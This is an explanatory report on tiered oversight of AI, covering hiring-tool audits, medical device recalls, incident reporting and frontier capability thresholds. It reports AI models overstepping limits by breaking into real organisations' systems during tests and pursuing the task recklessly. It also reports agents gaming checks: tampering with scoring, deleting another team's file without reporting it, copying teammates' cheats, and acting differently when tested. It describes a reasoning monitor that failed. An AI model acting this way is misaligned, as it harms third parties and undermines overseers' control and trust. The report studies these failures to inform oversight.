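A software vendor does have a reason to misclassify its system, and the Act's fines may be too small to outweigh it. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the 2026 regulation extended this protection to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces a fine of at most €300,000. If meeting the high-risk requirements would cost it €100,000, and it would have to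 pay the maximum fine and still comply if caught, misclassification would save money on average unless the chance of being caught was above 25%. That threshold would be lower if the company also lost customers or damaged its reputation, and higher if the fine were smaller.

As a compromise, an EU authority could read each new exemption claim within a set period, similar to Britain's 14-day objection period for low-risk trials, or it could check a random sample. If 10% of claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.9^30), though inspectors would still have to recognise it.

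Checking the database would still miss products whose providers decide they have no listed use. A provider has to register only if it accepts that its product has a listed use and then claims the exemption. If it decides that its program is not a recruitment tool, it does not have to register it or record its reasoning. To find such products, an authority would have to ask a random sample of employers what software they use to choose whom to interview, then look for each product in the database.

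## What audits and incident reports show about deployed AI

New York City has regulated hiring software for more than three years without surveying employers about what they use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, who compares how a hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

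The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose three employers buy the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The first interviews whoever scores highest, so it must publish an audit. The second gives the score 30% of the weight in its decision, and gives experience and a writing test 35% each. Because the score is not the heaviest factor, the second employer does not have to publish an audit. The third uses the program as the first does but breaks the law by not publishing one. An applicant who checked the second and third employers' websites would find no audit on either, and could not tell which employer had broken the law.

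### What a missing audit can mean

In *Null Compliance*, the study of 391 employers' websites, Wright and colleagues also list less obvious reasons why an audit or notice might be missing. An employer may lawfully send its notices by email, where the researchers could not see them. Or it may have paid for an audit and then broken the law by keeping it private.

Student investigators searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came from a list that included employers already known to have published audits, so the rate among all the city's employers could be lower. The students also missed some documents, and follow-up emails to employers turned up two more audits. Of the 26 employers that replied,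 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A longer search found more audits but a similar pattern. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies are evading it.

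Published audits may understate bias in hiring tools. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help an applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year.

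Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.86, while another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of those applicants were men and 100 were women, and the tool selected 60 of the men and 30 of the women, the true ratio would be about 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for missing data of this kind could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

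### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. A company can have several problems, so these counts don't show how many companies broke the law.

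Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. The comparison therefore measured how well DCWP checked employers that had already published audits, not how many others had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them.

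DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied mainly on complaints, which were a poor source of evidence. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. On one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer.

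DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review published audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Employers who decided that the law did not apply to them therefore remain largely unchecked. DCWP's approach may be changing, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities.

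### How soon manufacturers recall AI medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices have been in a tiered system from the start, and regulators know which ones are on the market. FDA has cleared 1,357 of them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most went through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but not to test it on patients first.

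In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

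That comparison exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices have not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The researchers also calculated the time to first recall using a method that accounts for short follow-up. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. Recalls still cluster early, with the yearly rate falling from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to 0.9%.

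Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Larger sales or more careful follow-up could produce the same pattern, because a recall usually means that someone found a fault, and widely used products give people more chances to find one.

### Whether clinical testing predicts recalls

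Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied an overlapping set of 903 devices and found a similar difference in the raw figures:

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
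|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model estimates a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The ranges are wide and overlap heavily. The model may also understate the benefit of testing because it holds later safety problems constant, and preventing those problems is one way a clinical study could prevent a recall.

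The strongest predictor of recall with a reasonably narrow range was whether the device included hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, and it may explain part of their result.

These figures allow a comparison of two rules for choosing an upper tier. If FDA had watched every device that had no clinical study or no information about one, it would have watched 44% of the devices and covered 70% of the recalls. If it had watched every device with hardware, it would have watched 26% of the devices and covered 67% of the recalls. The second rule looks more efficient, but some of those recalls may have concerned a faulty cable or battery rather than the AI. A regulator that wanted to find faulty algorithms might do better with the first rule.

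Neither study shows that testing a device would have prevented its recall, because manufacturers that pay for clinical studies may also write better software. Both studies probably miss some faults, since a manufacturer can correct software through an update not labeled a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count such updates.

### What device reports leave out

Reports of harm gave little public warning of these recalls. Ren and colleagues searched FDA's MAUDE database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 826 of the 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all recalled devices. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports.

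*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that few AI devices (5.2%) had a reported adverse event, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but they may also be newer or less used, or the harm they cause may be harder to trace to them. If software that reads scans misses a tumour and a doctor finds it a year later, the doctor may never connect the delay with the software.

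The reports that do reach FDA are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the event's location, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. These details matter for AI because a program may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients or equipment.

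A system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275) together accounted for 63% of the reports. The four largest product categories in the researchers' table account for only 82%, so their statement that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% cannot be right. Even with the lower figure, most AI devices had few reports or none.

The number of reports about a product is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described user errors, such as using expired test strips, and its manufacturer may simply have been diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Misfiled reports also hide many deaths involving other devices.

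The reporting form also has no place for some of the most likely faults in AI. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can see that the program is badly miscalibrated. The FDA's system collects reports about individual events, so nobody would file one about this fault.

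### Loss of performance after deployment

Drift is equally hard to report. An unchanged program may become less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat older patients. *A general framework* points out that neither change counts as an adverse event. The researchers propose that manufacturers tell FDA every three months about important changes in training data or conditions of use.

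The best-known figure for how often AI models lose performance comes from outside medicine. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. The pathology review warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will deteriorate. A small decline in a sales forecast would count towards the 91%, while a hospital program might stay accurate for years. The study supports checking for drift, but a regulator could not use 91% as the yearly drift rate to calculate how many systems have outgrown their tier.

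Hospitals could measure drift in their own tools, but many have no regular method for doing so. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, with staff relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

Monitoring AI becomes harder as people do less of the work themselves. When radiologists and a program both read an X-ray, a hospital can review the cases where they disagreed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that this check is impossible when the program reports on its own, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it called normal.

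The sample of X-rays that radiologists reread has to be large if errors are rare. Suppose the program used to miss disease in 0.5% of the X-rays it called normal and now misses it in 1%. In 300 rereadings, radiologists would expect three missed cases instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2,000, they would expect 20 instead of 10. If the hospital raised an alarm at 16 or more missed cases, it would have about an 84% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A small hospital could reach 2,000 rereadings only by pooling its results with others.

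### Legal duties to report AI incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) summarises the two main duties that the EU's AI Act will place on providers of high-risk systems after deployment. Article 72 will require them to collect data on a system's performance throughout its use. Article 73 will require them to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. Both duties depend on the high-risk classification, which does not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so they cannot yet produce a meaningful count of incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but the Act does not require the office to publish a total.

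California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

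For now, researchers depend on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which mostly contains events that journalists or other outsiders made public. Mumtaz and colleagues selected 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and disinformation. The organisation responsible had detected only 24 of them (5%) through its own monitoring. This is a poor estimate of how often companies find their own faults, because a company that fixes a fault early may never tell anyone. The database also favours newsworthy events, such as a chatbot's bizarre answer, and may miss less visible problems, such as a program that slightly underrates thousands of loan applicants.

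The researchers report that 77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and they label these cases "non-compliant". But they looked for evidence by searching news reports and database entries for relevant words, and journalists have little reason to describe a company's monitoring system. Most of the incidents also happened before the Act required this monitoring.

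They rated 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others, but much of this gap follows from the scoring method. They judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, so an incident that a company's own monitoring had found would tend to count as evidence of monitoring.

### Tests with the wrong label

Developers sometimes have far better records than the public databases. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was meant to have a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards included in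 Anthropic's released products. That level of oversight suited an isolated test but was too low for one connected to the internet.

Anthropic had searched the records of 141,006 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in that group, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's first public explanation was also too mild. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their written reasoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by pursuing their task recklessly and interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

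The company's researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the tests from intermediate points and changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 generally continued its attack when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the setting was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped in the original test once it concluded that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

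The wrong label therefore explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly explains what they did there. A separate case supports this reading. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

The label could also have misled the overseers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. The monitor had the same weakness as an inspector who relies on the form that put a system in the wrong tier. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that checked whether the machine was connected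 to the internet would not have needed to rely on the model's account.

Most of these findings come from Anthropic, whose models were involved. The company has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records and to Anthropic employees for an investigation. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

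### How much AI is in use

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it includes the number of runs searched. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A regulator would want the rate among runs with an open connection, since a model without one could not have reached a real system. That rate could be much higher, because many of the runs may have had no open connection.

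There is no total count of use for most deployed AI. Nobody knows how many New York employers use a tool that Local Law 144 covers. FDA's list of cleared devices counts products, so one that reads scans in 500 hospitals would count the same as one with no customers. The AI Incident Database does not list systems that worked without incident. As with medicines, a rise in reports could therefore mean more risk or just more use.

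Many AI providers could supply the missing usage count more easily than a drug company can. A drug company knows how many packs it sold but not how many patients took the tablets, whereas a provider that runs its software on its own servers can count every use. Regulators could ask for that count with each incident report, broken down by purpose where the provider knows it. It would be harder to count uses of software that customers run on their own computers, or to count how often employers use a general chatbot for hiring without telling the developer.

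## How fast AI capability crosses the limits of a tier

Developers of the most advanced AI models run their own tier systems, based on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. The companies set capability thresholds, test their models against them, and plan stricter safeguards for a model that reaches one. As in Britain's notifiable trials, the product's maker also chooses its tier. But a developer's next model may be able to do things its last one could not, so the developer has to keep checking whether the tier still fits.

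### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that automate or dramatically speed up research, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

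The third threshold depends on how a model is used as well as on its ability. An unchanged model could cross it if a company gave the model more access to the company's computers.

A model reaches the fourth threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, so their effective computing power grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. To apply the second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

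OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two main capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework did not describe the tests in detail or specify the response to a Critical model.

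Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has critical capability levels and, since 17 April 2026, lower "tracked" capability levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls for assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk at tracked levels, where the risk is significant but the model has not yet reached a critical level. Oversight therefore increases less at each boundary, so a developer gains less by keeping a model just below one.

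These thresholds are much vaguer than a clinical trial's triggers, such as more than 1% of a site's data fields being missing. Anthropic admits it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. This vagueness makes it hard for a developer to train a model to fall just short of a threshold such as "significantly help", but it also gives the developer a lot of freedom to decide what the phrase means. American ethics boards disagreed about what "minimal risk" meant even without a developer's commercial interest in the answer.

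### Moves to a stricter tier

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025, a model could stay under the standard safeguards, called ASL-2, only if Anthropic could show that its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could give novices serious help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out because of the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and related fields.

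OpenAI took a similar step soon afterwards. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

The most serious case so far concerned computer security. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors no higher than High for attacks on computer systems. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on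 such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI reached its conclusion the evening before the announcement, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It then tightened security around the model and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Some of that work had therefore been running under controls that OpenAI now considered too weak. A tier that applied only at release would not have covered this risk, because Astra was not yet on sale.

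With Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra, the developer acted because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, even though it had not shown this. Acting on that basis can be sensible even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose stricter safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an average of $500 million in harm if the model is over the threshold. They are worth the money if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 2%. A developer who followed this rule would often, and rightly, put safe models in the upper tier.

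The disadvantage is that precautionary moves provide little evidence of how accurate the classification is. A developer could test this later with a controlled trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, some with the model's help and some without. But by the time the results arrived, the developer would probably have released a stronger model and have little reason to settle whether the old one was classified correctly.

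Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to check from outside. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR's staff saw confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. That is close to the policy's threshold, but the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole, and many tasks are not well specified. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot repeat the assessment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

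A developer can also keep its thresholds and change what happens when a model reaches one. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but the change also means that a model can cross a threshold without Anthropic having to meet the standard it recommends. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone comparing two of its tier decisions has to check which version applied to each.

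### How quickly models improve

Anthropic has scored models on an index of overall capability. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, an improved version (October 2024) scores 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scores 140. Each gain took about four months, but the second was more than twice as large as the first.

An index of this kind is useful for deciding when to retest a model, but not for choosing its tier. A model could gain 10 points by getting better at mathematics and office work while learning nothing new about pathogens, or gain only two points overall while becoming much better at breaking into computers.

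A developer that guarded a threshold with a single test, run once a year, might see a score far below the threshold and then one far above it, before it had time to prepare the safeguards. Tests also become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes of many benchmarks in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Once models score nearly 100% on a test, the developer has to build a harder one before it can tell whether the next model is more dangerous.

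Models also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given level of test performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level.

The rate also depends on the task. In another study that *The Price of Progress* cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous task should therefore measure the cost of that task instead of applying a general rate.

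Lower running costs let more people afford to use the abilities a model already has. If a task costs $10,000 in computing today and the cost falls 10-fold a year, it will cost $100 in two years (10,000/10²). A student could then afford an attack that only a well-funded group can afford today. Falling costs can also bring a model within the cost limit in Anthropic's fourth threshold, which is five times the cost of the company's researchers. A model that could replace them at 50 times their cost would reach that limit in a year at the same 10-fold fall, without becoming any more capable.

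### How a compute threshold ages

The computing power needed to train a model to a given performance also falls, but at a different rate and for partly different reasons. A provider can charge less to run a model by renting cheaper chips or lowering its profit margin, but neither reduces the number of operations used in training. That number falls when developers find better methods or better data. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the training operations needed for a given performance halve about every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year.

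If an ability needs 10^25 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the number needed after *t* years is

10^25 / 3^*t*

The computation needed to train a model with the same ability falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the threshold. At this rate, after only five months a developer would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly what Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

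The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from about five to 14 months, so after two years the same ability could need anywhere from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Even the higher figure is well below the EU's threshold. The data also end in 2023, and progress in training has sped up since then, as OpenAI's figures below indicate.

The European Commission could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep it at the same level of ability. The upper tier would then fill with models that were dangerous by 2025 standards but are ordinary in 2027, including many from small companies. Whether the threshold should fall depends on the tier's purpose. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer because its competitors can do more, so the threshold should fall if the tier is meant to address that risk. But the AI Act defines the upper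 tier by comparison with the most advanced models. A threshold meant to single them out should rise as they improve, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes.

Developers also make models more capable after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. The usual estimate of training computation, six operations per parameter for each training token, covers pretraining, so an outsider who relies on it may miss much of the computation that made the model capable.

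### Why capability does not rank conduct

A capability tier reflects what a model could do, not how it tends to behave. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each version of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

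| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, cheated almost eight times as often as the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Sorting models by capability would put the one that cheated most in a tier with lighter oversight.

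The harm a model does depends on both how often it misbehaves and how much damage it does each time, so the strongest models don't necessarily need less oversight. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra would do more harm if each of its cheats was more than about 79 times as damaging. That is conceivable if one model is tidying files while the other can break into a bank. A developer therefore has to measure both ability and conduct, even if the result on one of them is good.

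Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the work that agents do, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be due to chance. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a low rate in testing does not guarantee a low rate in use.

How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models on how cheating spreads through groups of agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents copied the teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests one agent at a time could correctly measure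 a low rate of cheating and still put a large team of the same agents in too low a tier.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

If compute thresholds become outdated and tests stop being useful, developers need something else to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they track how well models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to do this. Developers would agree on a limit for this measure and not train beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

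The measure works as follows. A model reads text it has not seen before, one token at a time, and gives a probability to the token that comes next. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but does not know what those abilities will be.

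OpenAI published scores for 13 models tested on computer code from its own projects, where a lower score is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, models would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the best model's score. At the new rate, they would take less than eight months. The new rate is based on less than a year of model releases, so it could change considerably as OpenAI adds more.

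Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it improves when developers find more efficient methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers it for this reason. A limit on perplexity would not become outdated in the way that a limit of 10^25 operations does.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage reproduces, illustrate the first point:

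| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, so its loss is lower, but it scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

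A limit on perplexity is easy to game in principle. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. A less obvious trick would also work. If the model gave one token in 1,000 a probability of e^−100, that token alone would add 0.1 to the average loss, as much as OpenAI's models improved in four and a half years at the old rate. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch egregious tricks, but they note that some changes in training could raise perplexity for legitimate reasons.

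Two honest developers can also get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the first model scores 0.92 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window. An outside body could fix this by dividing each total by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same secret text. For now, each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not scores.

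Under a limit, developers could also keep finding better training methods without using them, and then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay provides more time and a first standard can be improved. They would prefer it to also restrict research into more efficient training.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity would be most useful as an early warning, since a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, while there is still time to prepare safeguards. It would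 be a poor way to decide that a finished model belongs in a lighter tier, because o3 would have looked no more capable than GPT-4o by that measure.

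## Rules for moving an AI system to closer or lighter oversight

A warning sign such as a falling perplexity score protects people only if someone is required to act on it. Re-tiering rules set out what triggers a review of an AI system, how much evidence is needed to move it to closer or lighter oversight, and who decides. The EU, the FDA and Utah already have such rules for some systems, and members of Congress have proposed others for the most capable models.

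### What prompts a new classification

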